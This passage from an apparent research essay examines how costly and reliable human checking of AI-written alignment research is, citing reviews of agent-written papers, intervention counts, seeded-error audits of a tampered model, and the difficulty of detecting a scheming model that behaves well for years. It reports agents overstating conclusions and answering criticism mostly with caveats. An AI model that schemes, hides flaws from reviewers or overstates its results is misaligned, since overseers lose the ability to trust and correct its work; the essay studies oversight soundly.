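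The original authors rejected both AI-written papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ideas too early and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. In the second paper, for instance, they tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. A repeat of that project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

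An acceptance rate of zero makes the cost-to-value ratio infinite. Kirgis and colleagues report that this kind of review takes experts days but do not give the number of hours. The more general problem is that these reviewers had already spent months answering the same question. Their verdicts are a good standard for testing other reviewers, but if checking normally required someone to do the research first, using AI would save no time.

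The study gives the sceptics only partial support. No simple criterion exists for judging an open-ended paper, yet the reviewers were confident and gave specific reasons. AI reviewers found many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision. However, the agents' reviewer mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were poor, so the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers can recognise a good one.

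Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They plan to repeat the study with more papers and newer models.

### Why interventions are not checking cost

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a much larger number of research tasks. It reports that, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, which probably leaves out much of the work that is hardest to check.

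This count is an imperfect measure of checking because an intervention can also be an instruction, an answer to an agent's question or a change of plan. The count leaves out how long each intervention took. A researcher who sends six short instructions that take ten minutes in total has intervened six times as often as one who watches an agent for three hours and corrects it once. A researcher who spends two hours reading a finished result and accepts it adds nothing to the count. The figure also excludes failed tasks, on which people may have spent hours before discovering the failure.

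Interventions could become rarer because agents need less correction, or because researchers have stopped checking their work. To tell which, OpenAI would have to record how long researchers spend reading agents' work and how many faults they miss.

Another figure from OpenAI suggests that reading time is limited. By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If checking took a third as long as the agents ran, it would fill the whole working day. Either checking is much faster than that, or people leave much of the work unchecked.

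### Giving safety researchers faulty work

A more direct approach is to test the reviewers. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them about the flaws. If they miss fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to find subtle ones. The proposal's author now thinks that it "mostly doesn't work in its current form", though a similar approach might work.

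Any seeded-error study of alignment research would face the usual difficulties of such studies, and few people are qualified to take part. If each review takes a day, a test with 60 planted errors would require 60 days of expert work. A good result would also show little about errors that nobody knew how to plant.

The nearest precedent the post cites is a study by Marks and colleagues, in which several teams used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to investigate a model that someone had tampered with. The people who altered the model knew what was wrong, so they could score the teams. Researchers could use the same design to measure how many hours an audit takes and how often it fails. But it tests whether people can find a fault in a model, which is a different skill from finding one in an argument that a model is safe.

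### What researchers could measure, and when

Alignment research includes work with very different kinds of ground truth:

| Kind of work | When the right verdict is available | What a study can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Code, experiments, and fixes for failures that have benchmarks | Now | Hours, acceptance rate and missed errors |
| Questions that people have answered but not yet published | When those people grade the output | The same, for a small number of questions |
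| Claims about how models behave or which training methods work | After replication or refutation | Hours now, missed errors later |
| Choosing research directions | Rarely, because nobody pursues most of the alternatives | Hours, and how far experts disagree |
| Estimating whether an advanced model is scheming | Perhaps never | Hours, and how far experts disagree |

Using unpublished questions is the most promising way to extend measurement beyond benchmarks. Researchers could repeat the study by Kirgis and colleagues with a second group of qualified reviewers who have not worked on the question. This group would check the AI's answers under random time limits, and the original authors' verdicts would serve as ground truth. Bowkis and colleagues similarly suggest using finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen in training. Both approaches cover only questions that people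 have answered.

When it takes a long time to learn whether a result is correct, a team can record each reviewer's verdict, confidence and hours now and score them when someone replicates or refutes the result. One drawback is that the scores will always describe old models, for example models three generations behind if replication takes 18 months and a new generation arrives every six. Another is that people tend to replicate surprising or influential results and rarely return to work that reviewers rejected, so false rejections stay hidden. Choosing results for replication at random, including some that reviewers rejected, would correct this, but it would take a lot of work. Even after 50 replications of accepted claims, two failures would give an estimated error rate of 4%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 14%.

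A late failure also may not show whose work was at fault. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes a product that works only if a hundred people do their parts correctly. When it fails, a person who built one connector still cannot tell whether that connector was to blame. If a safety technique built on dozens of AI-written studies stopped working, researchers could similarly struggle to tell which reviewers had missed something.

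Waiting to see how an advanced model behaves would not prove that the final judgement about it was right, because a scheming model might behave well for years. Even if failures always became visible, testing the risk estimates would take many models. If assessments put each model's risk at 1% and it was really 5%, developers would have to release 59 models to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and that failure could be a catastrophe.

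Researchers can still record how long such an assessment takes and give the same evidence to several teams that work separately. If one team puts the risk at 1% and another at 20%, at least one of them is off by a factor of more than four, and more hours of checking have not yet produced a reliable answer. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the teams might share a mistaken assumption.
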